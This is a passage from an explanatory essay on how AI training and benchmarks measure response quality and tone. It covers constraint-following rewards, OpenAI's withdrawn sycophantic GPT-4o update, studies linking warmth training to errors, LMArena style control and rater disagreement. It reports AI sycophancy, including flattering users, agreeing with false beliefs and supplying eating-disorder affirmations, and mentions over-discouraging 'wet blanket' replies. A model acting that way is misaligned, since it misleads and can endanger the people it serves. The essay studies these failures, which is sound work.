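Training on the checker alone improved only format and length, the measure closest to what the checkers reward, and lowered usefulness by almost nine points. CALIF left usefulness roughly unchanged. It scored below the original model in five comparisons. Three of these were on usefulness, each by less than a point.

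The harm varied by model. Six of the 14 improvements from training with the checker alone came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning, which was the strongest of the five models on all nine measures before training. More capable models may be better able to follow a constraint and still do the task, but this is one case, and the model's response quality on IFBench also fell.

Yoon and colleagues also tried an LLM judge's assessment as the bonus. With a stronger model as judge, Tülu's response quality reached 5.43, against 5.23 with CALIF, but CALIF did better on the other ten measures. The judge used the same instructions in training as in the test of response quality, which gave the judge-based bonus an advantage on that measure.

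### Could the models have avoided the loss?

Some IFBench constraints make a good answer impossible. One is "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and another requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and "not answer the actual request". A third requires it to copy a stretch of words. A model that obeys any of these will score very low on response quality, because the judges assess the reply as an answer to the request.

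These three types can account for only part of the decline. If all 58 types were equally common, the three would appear in about 5% of prompts. Even if quality fell from 10 to 1 on all of those prompts, the average would drop by less than 0.5, but it dropped by 1.55. Constraints like these may also lower quality on other prompts through training. At least three of Pyatkin and colleagues' 29 training constraints require the model to copy text instead of doing the task, and a model rewarded for ignoring the request on those prompts could start ignoring requests on others.

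Many other constraints allow an answer but make it worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. No model could write its best summary under that rule, so obeying the user lowers the quality somewhat.

Yoon and colleagues' most useful evidence on this point comes from prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. On these prompts, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points after training on the checker alone, but was unchanged (+0.01) under CALIF. Most of that drop must have been avoidable, because the model's replies before training had met the same constraints at a higher average quality. The code explanation that shrank to "config" is one example.

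On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checker alone and 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison is less reliable because CALIF's models passed fewer new prompts, and these may have been the ones where following the constraints did little harm to quality.

### Does any of this concern tone?

Neither study measured tone separately or reported ratings by people. The judges' instructions, which Yoon and colleagues took from Pyatkin and colleagues, list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The criterion closest to tone is whether a reply is "original and engaging". Because the instructions also favor thoroughness, some of the decline may reflect shorter replies, which a user in a hurry might not mind. Replies like "config" are bad by any standard, but the average fall of 1.55 points depends on how the judges score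 less extreme cases.

The experiments do show that qualities missing from the reward can suffer when they get in the way of the checks, as tone sometimes does. In a condolence message limited to 30 words, "please accept my deepest sympathy" uses up a sixth of the limit, and training on the checker alone does not reward keeping it. If the limit is 300 words, the phrase fits easily and warmth may survive the training, just as arithmetic did. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and someone could test it by training a model on word limits and having readers rate its condolence messages before and after.

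CALIF might protect tone without measuring it. If a request includes "be warm" and a word limit, and only the word limit is a checkable constraint, the likelihood term favours the wording the original model would have used for a warm message. The same term would also preserve the original model's faults, so if that model was effusive, CALIF would do little to correct that.

### Which rankings rely on IFBench?

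Yoon and colleagues write that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, assesses instruction following by constraint satisfaction on IFBench alone, and that several technical reports on frontier models do the same. The company does score instruction following this way, but its main ranking no longer includes IFBench. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company added IFBench to its Intelligence Index in August 2025 and removed it in June 2026.

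The November 2026 version of the index combines nine other tests, most of them on coding, science or knowledge. In one test, which carries 15% of the weight, LLM judges decide which of two pieces of office work is better analysed and which is more professionally presented. The headline ranking has therefore moved away from checkable constraints and now includes some subjective judgement.

Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results separately. It uses 294 prompts, five attempts at each and the loose version of the checker. Its *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. With so few prompts, each score could have a sampling margin of as much as four points, so the scores don't reliably rank the top three. The page accurately describes the benchmark as a test of "precise instruction-following"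 with verifiable constraints, but it shows no measure of response quality beside the score.

The same company also has AA-PersonalityBench, which measures how models communicate, using 30 traits that judges assess and 21 features that it measures directly. It is not one of the nine tests in the index, so its results don't affect a model's headline rank. Someone choosing a model to write condolence messages would have to look up the IFBench and personality results separately, and neither would show whether the model stays warm within an 80-word limit.

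## What went wrong when a model's tone was not measured, or was over-rewarded?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear even when it was false or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

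The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### How approval entered the reward

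OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply on such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI described the mistake more simply as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

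A hypothetical example shows how changes can pass tests separately but fail in combination. Suppose a frank reply scores 80 on the primary signal and 60 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 60 and 90, and each of three changes moves 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to user approval.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 |
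| 15% (one change) | 77 | 64.5 |
| 30% (two changes) | 74 | 69 |
| 45% (all three) | 71 | 73.5 |

Training favours the frank reply after any one or two of the changes, and the flattering reply after all three.

OpenAI did not publish its weights, or results for a version trained without the new signal. It wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". Its explanation fits other research. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that link sycophancy to training on people's preferences, including a formal argument by Shapira and colleagues that such training can amplify biases in the preference data.

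### What the tests showed

OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
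| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. The company gave more weight to its good metrics than to their unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, better automated tests and fuller release notes. In its first statement, it had also said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose among several default personalities.

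### Was tone left out?

A failure to measure tone only partly explains OpenAI's sycophantic release. OpenAI's automated tests already covered personality, and its testers were paying close attention to tone, but they had no separate measure of sycophancy. Such a score might have given the testers' doubts enough weight to delay the release. Huang and colleagues' results also show the need for separate scores, because their overall average hid most of GPT-5's drop in advice restraint.

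The case is also a problem for proposals to fix benchmarks by adding subjective ratings, because a thumbs-up is a subjective rating. Training on verifiable rewards hurt quality because the reward ignored it, but here the reward included users' reactions, which helped cause the fault. Even millions of ratings would not average out a preference for agreeable replies that users share. Messick warned about this kind of reliable but irrelevant variance.

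A better test of instruction following might not have caught the problem either. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT supplied them. The reply was dangerous because it followed the user's instructions, including the one about tone.

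### Training models to be warmer

Training a model to sound kind might push it towards flattery, as rewarding it for approval might. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) at the University of Oxford tested this on five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o make all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer in style without changing their content. They then trained each model on the rewritten conversations and compared it with its original version.

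The original and warmth-trained models answered the same kinds of questions, which covered medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

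The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, or a mistaken belief such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

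These are averages, adjusted in most rows for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is high compared with these averages.

In one example, a user asks a warm version of Mistral Small who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The reply contains an apology for an earlier mix-up, the words "You're absolutely right", and the answer John Swinney. The user had not proposed an answer, and the correct one was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

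There was little sign of the problem on standard tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on school mathematics, except that Llama 8B dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, errors still rose by an average of 7.0 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a cold version of the conversations to check whether any retraining would have increased errors in the same way. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

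The two versions differed in more than warmth, as the researchers acknowledge. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions. The warm instructions specified the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and validation of the user's feelings, while the cold ones specified concise, direct and information-focused text. Some of the harm may therefore come from learning to validate people, and some of the cold models' advantage from learning to be direct. Warm writing doesn't always involve much validation, and a condolence message is one example.

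### The missing neutral version

A cleaner comparison would train a model on the same conversations with their original wording. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models of about 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. Averaging its results over the three models gives these accuracies.

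| Test | Before training | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

Training on the original wording did as much damage as training on the warm wording. Shi and colleagues attribute this damage to a mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions, and conclude that warmth is not the root cause. They present strong evidence that, for small models trained this way, a before-and-after comparison would lead researchers to blame warmth for losses that neutral text would also cause.

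The study by Shi and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute about the Oxford result, because the tests differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, and tone can do little to affect the answers to those. The Oxford team asked for open-ended replies, and when it tried multiple-choice questions, it too found little harm. General knowledge was the only subject tested with open-ended questions in both studies. On those questions, warm wording scored four points lower than the original wording for two of the three models and nine points higher for the third.

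Shi and colleagues' test of sycophancy could not have shown much of an increase, because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any training.

They also tried matching tone to the task. In a second experiment, with 4,803 examples, they taught models to be direct about mathematics and law, professional about medicine, firm with mistaken users and warm with people in distress. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, models trained this way averaged 52% for honesty, against 35% for models trained on uniformly warm replies to the same prompts. The adaptive version was also about 15 points more honest with the longer conversations, and it scored higher for every model in both experiments. Indiscriminate warmth does seem to reduce honesty, even in a study whose title defends empathy. However, the adaptive replies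 differed in firmness as well as warmth, so the gap may come from teaching models to disagree.

Another 2026 result suggests that the trade-off between warmth and safety is avoidable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models on less agreeable personas improved safety, while measured warmth rose in every model.

Warmth scores also call for some caution. Both this work on personas and the Oxford study scored text automatically. The Oxford measure, SocioT Warmth, is based on how much more probable a text is after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues had people judge which of two replies was more empathetic, this measure matched their choice only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. The Oxford team also had people rate its models' replies, and those raters did find the warm models warmer.

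### Subtracting style from a popularity vote

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by user votes. A user writes a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the user picks the better one. These votes automatically reflect tone, but they can also reward charm when a model's answers are weak.

The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β chosen to fit the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site's operators added style to it. With *p* for the probability that model A beats model B,

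log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β_A − β_B + γ*z*

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, *z* starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for far more between replies of 40 and 20 tokens than between replies of 520 and 500. LMSYS also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with its own γ.

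Suppose we compare a warm model's reply with a plain model's 1,000 times, and let *z* be 1 when the warm model's reply is warmer and −1 when the plain model's is.

| Warmer reply | Votes | Won by the warm model |
|---|---|---|
| The warm model's | 800 | 448 (56%) |
| The plain model's | 200 | 80 (40%) |

The warm model wins 528 votes, or 52.8%, and ranks first. The logarithms for the two rows are 0.24, which equals the difference in strength plus γ, and −0.41, which equals the difference in strength minus γ. Solving for both gives γ = 0.32 and a difference in strength of −0.08. If the replies were equally warm, the warm model would win only 48% of votes and the plain model would rank first.

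The calculation works because the plain model sometimes writes the warmer reply. If it never did, no one could tell from these votes whether the warm model won because of its tone or its answers.

When LMSYS applied the method to real votes in 2024, the top model stayed first but others moved a long way.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
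| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emotional tone and emoji counts to the regression used to rank models. A language model sorted replies into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena's operators had already complained about the Llama entry, saying in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

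Very positive replies won 64% of votes against neutral ones. In the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the one for length, which suggests that tone itself explains only a little of this advantage. Longer replies, or better models that also write cheerfully, could account for much of the rest. LMSYS and Chen and colleagues both warn that their results are observational, so the style effects they measured may still reflect differences in quality.

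LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a sample reply for each sentiment class, and the samples show how hard it is to separate tone from correctness. The "very negative" sample correctly tells a user that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense. The "negative" one scolds a user about pronouns and then says that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. If replies like the second lose votes, the reason may be the wrong answer rather than the tone.

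Style control is useful for comparing the quality of models' answers regardless of presentation, but it is the wrong correction when the presentation is what the user asked for. If people prefer the warmer of two condolence messages, the regression treats part of that preference as a distraction, much as LLMBar treats an engaging tone in a reply to the wrong request. A scale from negative to positive also doesn't capture whether a tone suits the request. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts like "Roast me", where users had asked for an insult.

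### What developers test now

By 2026 developers were reporting some of these traits when they released models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in the previous version, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning those that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Publishing both results is sensible because a developer could reduce flattery simply by making a model unpleasant, which would look like progress if only sycophancy were measured.

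Anthropic relies largely on an automated behavioural audit, in which one language model plays users in many invented scenarios and another scores the resulting conversations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores for warmth, for drift in the model's character during a conversation, and for whether its behaviour is good for the user and respects the user's autonomy. Anthropic also compared Claude Mythos Preview with other companies' models using Petri, its open-source auditing tool. It used the behavioural audit again for Mythos 5.1 in September.

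Google reports a single result for tone, next to its results for safety and unjustified refusals. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports an improvement in tone over Gemini 3.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card reports "slight regressions in tone" but says they don't affect the model's overall safety, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card reports performance similar to 3.6. The scores come from automated evaluation, not human raters. Because each score measures a change from an earlier model, a series of them can show that tone is getting worse but not how good it was at the start.

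*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an outside audit of Google's models, scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants, versions 2.0 to 3.0, on separate five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific a refusal was. Keough argues that the usual pass/fail tests hide milder cases in which a model puts validating the user ahead of accuracy. A reply that praises a business plan for three paragraphs and mentions its fatal flaw in the fourth might pass a yes/no test for honesty, but a graded scale can record how much of the reply was flattery.

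## When people disagree about tone, is that error or information?

Automated scores for tone need checking against people's ratings, and people disagree. Suppose seven of ten readers find a condolence message warm. A benchmark builder who thinks the message either is warm or isn't will conclude that at least three readers made a mistake, and will average the ratings or drop the outliers. A builder who thinks all ten may be right about how the message reads to them will keep every rating.

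### Mistakes around a correct answer

For decades, researchers usually treated disagreement as error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among raters, traces many of the methods based on this view to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. Their method assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then gives more weight to the raters who seem accurate, guesses the labels again, and repeats the process until the results stop changing.

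Suppose the method has estimated that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first calls a message warm and the others say it isn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the message is warm are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

or a probability of 80%, so the accurate rater outvotes the other two. LLMBar's builders acted on a similar view when they discarded pairs that had no clear answer.

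The best argument for treating disagreement as noise is that people also disagree with themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If a reader calls the same message warm on Monday and cold on Thursday, it is hard to say which perspective the data should preserve.

This inconsistency also sets a baseline for disagreement between people. Two raters with identical tastes who were equally inconsistent would disagree with each other 25% of the time, as often as one rater answering twice would change their answer. Pairs of AlpacaFarm's raters preferred different replies about 38% of the time. If they were as inconsistent as Abercrombie's raters, about two-thirds of that disagreement could have arisen without any difference in taste. This comparison is rough because the tasks were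 different.

The method's weakness is that it measures readers' accuracy by their agreement with each other. If six of ten readers prefer restraint and four prefer open emotion, it will rate the four as less accurate and discount their votes, even if each is perfectly consistent.

### Readers who want different things

Perspectivism is language researchers' name for the view that disagreement is information. Cabitza and colleagues set it out formally in 2023, and Aroyo and Welty had already questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced labels reflect a single truth. According to *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), Barbara Plank prefers the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" could imply that someone is wrong. The same paper distinguishes weak perspectivism, which keeps several perspectives while people label the data, from strong perspectivism, which also builds them into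 a model's output.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that people who compare two replies weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently. Better instructions can prevent misreadings and slips, but they can't make everyone want the same thing. The paper cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets. Zhang and colleagues attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. When developers merge such ratings into one label, a model earns the same reward for a decisive choice when raters were split as when they agreed.

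Xu and colleagues would keep the variation between raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), even where it doesn't improve a model. That is a claim about whose preferences should count, so no statistic could settle it. They concede that keeping every rating costs more and that genuine variation is difficult to tell from error. They also point out that a single decision needn't erase dissent. A court publishes dissenting opinions with its binding ruling, and a benchmark could publish the individual ratings with its single score.

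Another common argument for perspectivism is weaker because it relies on a pattern that random errors would also produce. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. If every rater randomly misjudges one message in five, a thousand ratings will still split about 80 to 20. Better evidence would be that the same readers give the same answers when asked again and take the same side on other messages.

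### Dividing the variance

Researchers can look for such patterns by having each reader score each message twice, with enough time in between that she doesn't remember her first score. In this invented example, four readers score four condolence messages from 1 to 10 for how well the tone suits a bereaved colleague.

| Message | Dora | Emil | Fay | Gus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, with a memory of Maria | 8, 9 | 6, 5 | 9, 8 | 6, 9 | 7.5 |
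| Restrained | 9, 8 | 5, 6 | 7, 4 | 4, 5 | 6.0 |
| Effusive | 5, 6 | 3, 2 | 8, 9 | 8, 7 | 6.0 |
| Form letter | 6, 5 | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 4.5 |
| Average | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The ratings vary for four reasons:

- *Response.* Some messages are better than others. All four readers put the personal message three points above the form letter, on average.
- *Rater.* Some readers are more severe. Emil's average is three points below Dora's.
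- *Rater-by-response.* Readers differ about particular messages. Dora and Emil prefer the restrained message to the effusive one, and Fay and Gus prefer the effusive one.
- *Leftover error.* Fay gave the restrained message 7 the first time and 4 the second.

An analysis of variance calculates a mean square for each source, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations free to vary. The mean squares for responses and raters also include rater-by-response variation and leftover error, and the mean square for rater-by-response also includes leftover error. Subtracting this extra variation and dividing by the number of ratings behind each average (eight for a response or a rater, two for a combination) gives the variance due to each source.

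| Source | Mean square | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 12 | (12 − 4) / 8 = 1.0 | 20% |
| Rater | 16 | (16 − 4) / 8 = 1.5 | 30% |
| Rater-by-response | 4 | (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 | 30% |
| Leftover error | 1 | 1.0 | 20% |

The disagreement in these ratings is partly error and partly information. Noise accounts for 20% of the variance, and steady differences in what readers like account for 30%. In a real study, four readers and four messages would be far too few to estimate these shares well.

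Most datasets have only one rating from each person for each response, so researchers can't separate the last two sources. For example, the reliability formula that Huang and colleagues used for their LLM judges has a single term for both. Here that term would cover half of the variance, and a researcher who treated it all as error would mislabel three-fifths of that half.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for labels such as "true" and "false". They attribute variation to the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, temporary conditions such as tiredness, and the fit between a particular rater and item. They found evidence of all four in a dataset of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, a task that looks much more objective than judging warmth. Their test of whether a task behaves as if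 it has one shared truth or a different truth for each rater can help researchers decide whether to merge the labels.

### Correcting for severity

Differences in strictness are the easiest source of disagreement to remove. Subtracting each reader's own average leaves Dora and Emil with identical mean scores for every message, as it does Fay and Gus. The four readers therefore held only two distinct opinions, and those who shared an opinion differed only in how strictly they scored.

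Whether severity matters depends on the question. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which applies this kind of analysis to language models as raters, gives one coefficient for relative comparisons and another for absolute scores. If every reader scores every message, severity shifts all the messages equally and can't change their order. The reliability of one reader's ranking leaves it out:

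1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5 + 1.0) ≈ 0.29

If the question is whether a message deserves at least a 6, a severe reader can change the answer, so severity counts as error:

1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.0) = 0.20

Severity also distorts comparisons when readers score different messages. If Emil scored only model A's messages and Dora only model B's, the difference in their severity alone would put A three points behind. Subtracting each reader's average fixes this if each reader sees a similar mix of messages from both models. But if each reader sees only one model's messages, it also removes any real difference between the models.

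### What averaging can and can't do

Leftover error shrinks when more people rate the same message. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how fast reliability grows. If *ρ* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of *k* comparable raters is

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten raters with a reliability of 0.30 each, this gives

10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30) = 3.0 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81

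| Raters | Reliability of their mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

The first few raters help most, and going from 0.81 to 0.90 takes eleven more raters. People agree more when they rate ordinary office writing. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had people imagine receiving an email from a colleague and rate its politeness from 1 to 5. The emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron or were rewritten versions. The raters' agreement was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, the mean rating has a reliability of about 0.83 with the study's average of 6.7 raters per email. So frequent disagreement between two people about politeness is a poor reason to leave it out of a benchmark that can use seven raters per item.

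The formula treats differences in taste as noise, along with the slips. That is reasonable if we only want the average reader's opinion. In the invented ratings, the mean of ten readers like these would have a reliability of 0.80 and would give both the restrained and effusive messages a 6. But after adjusting for how severely each reader scores, no reader rates either message a 6. Dora and Emil give the restrained message 7.5 and the effusive one 4.5, while Fay and Gus do the reverse.

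More readers would make that 6 more precise but no more informative. The high reliability comes from messages on which everyone agrees, such as the personal one and the form letter, and says little about the two on which readers split. A model that always wrote restrained messages would tie with one that always wrote effusive ones, although each would suit only half of the readers. Reporting the pairs separately solves the problem:

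| Message | Dora and Emil | Fay and Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 7 | 8 |
| Restrained | 7 | 5 |
| Effusive | 4 | 8 |
| Form letter | 4 | 5 |

The personal message is the best choice for someone who doesn't know the reader's taste. Someone who knows that a colleague dislikes displays of emotion could also send the restrained message.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

Researchers met the same problem in grading long before language models. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to reveal differences of opinion.

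They found more disagreement than they had hoped for. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. These figures exaggerate the disagreement between typical readers, because a single eccentric reader among the 53 could add a grade to a paper's range. The median correlation between two readers is a better guide, but at 0.31 it is still low.

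The Spearman–Brown formula, however, gives a reliability of about 0.82 for the mean grade of ten such readers and about 0.96 for the mean of all 53. The average grades were therefore highly repeatable, even though almost any two readers would have disagreed about them.

Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. More than half of the variability in grades was random or unique to one reader. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit, and five "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences. The schools put different weight on ideas, organisation, wording, correct grammar and punctuation, and "flavor", roughly the style and personality of the writing.

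Readers in each profession agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. Lawyers, for example, did not share a distinct standard, so averaging scores separately for each profession would probably have missed the groups of readers who did.

Groups found this way can also be due to chance. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) studied 20 readers and 38 essays. They found strong general agreement and three weak groups, which they said might be due to chance. The 1961 study was much larger, but the safeguard for both is to check that the same readers still group together on new essays. Likewise, Dora and Emil's scores should be reported as a group's only if the two side with each other on the next ten condolence messages.

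### Background and culture

Researchers more often group raters by background, because they can record it in advance. In *CULEMO* (2025), people from different countries labelled the emotion that the same events would evoke. Neutral labels made up 87% of the total in German, 58% in Arabic and 50.5% in English. Anger made up 29.5% of the labels in Amharic, 22% in Arabic and 21.5% in Spanish.

Differences this large are hard to explain as careless mistakes, because one country's raters would have to err in the same direction. But the differences may not be purely cultural, since translation and the choice of raters can also shift the labels. The labels also record the emotion an event evokes, not the tone of a reply to it. Still, if German readers expect less emotion, a condolence message that Americans find suitably warm could seem effusive to them.

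The German raters' leaning towards "neutral" looks like rater severity in the variance table, so the usual correction, subtracting each rater's average, would hide this difference. That does no harm when comparing two models' messages, but a company that wants to know whether German customers find its chatbot overbearing needs the uncorrected scores.

A person's background still predicts their taste only roughly. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits don't consistently explain how people label sentiment or word similarity. For offensive language, one study they cite found that people's moral values mattered more than where they came from. Xu and Jurgens also warn against the ecological fallacy, here the assumption that a person rates the way their group does on average.

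*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) treats some disagreement as error and some as information. Its statistical model uses raters' backgrounds to discard noisy ratings while keeping disagreements that follow group lines. On synthetic data in which groups really did disagree, it recovered the true labels better than standard methods of merging ratings. If the relevant groups are schools of thought that cut across backgrounds, as among the essay readers, a method like this could discard their disagreements as noise.

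### Readers who would accept either answer

A single reader may also have more than one answer in mind, although the discussion so far assumes otherwise. A reader may think that "Is this message effusive?" deserves a yes if the colleagues barely know each other and a no if they are friends. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the context is missing or the definition of the quality is incomplete, and most rating tasks hide it by forcing people to choose one answer.

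Forcing readers to choose one answer can also make careful people look careless. If a reader finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random each time she is asked, she will contradict herself on about half of such questions. If half of a survey's questions were of this kind and she answered the rest consistently, her overall inconsistency would be about 25%, the same rate Abercrombie and colleagues found. Some of the remaining error in tone ratings may therefore come from the question rather than the reader.

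Forced choices also lose information. Suppose 35% of readers answer yes when asked whether a message is effusive, and 65% answer no.

| What readers think | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 35% | 20% |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 65% | 50% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 30% |
| Forced to choose, answer "yes" | 35% | 35% |
| Would accept "yes" | 35% | 50% |

In case B, the undecided readers split evenly, so the forced answers match those in case A. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the forced answers alone can distinguish such cases. They recommend asking each reader for a response set, meaning every answer the reader considers reasonable.

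How raters settle doubtful cases matters when developers choose an LLM judge by how well it matches people, because judges and people may settle them differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for both a forced choice, meaning a single answer, and a response set, meaning every answer it would accept. When rating the fluency of summaries, some judges that chose the negative answer also accepted the positive one about 10% of the time, while others did so 53% of the time. Two judges could therefore accept the same answers and still make different forced choices.

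In Guerdan and colleagues' published results, which cover nine models, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement led to performance as much as 31% worse than choosing by response sets. In their toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best. Mistral Small came second to last on that measure but first when they compared response sets.

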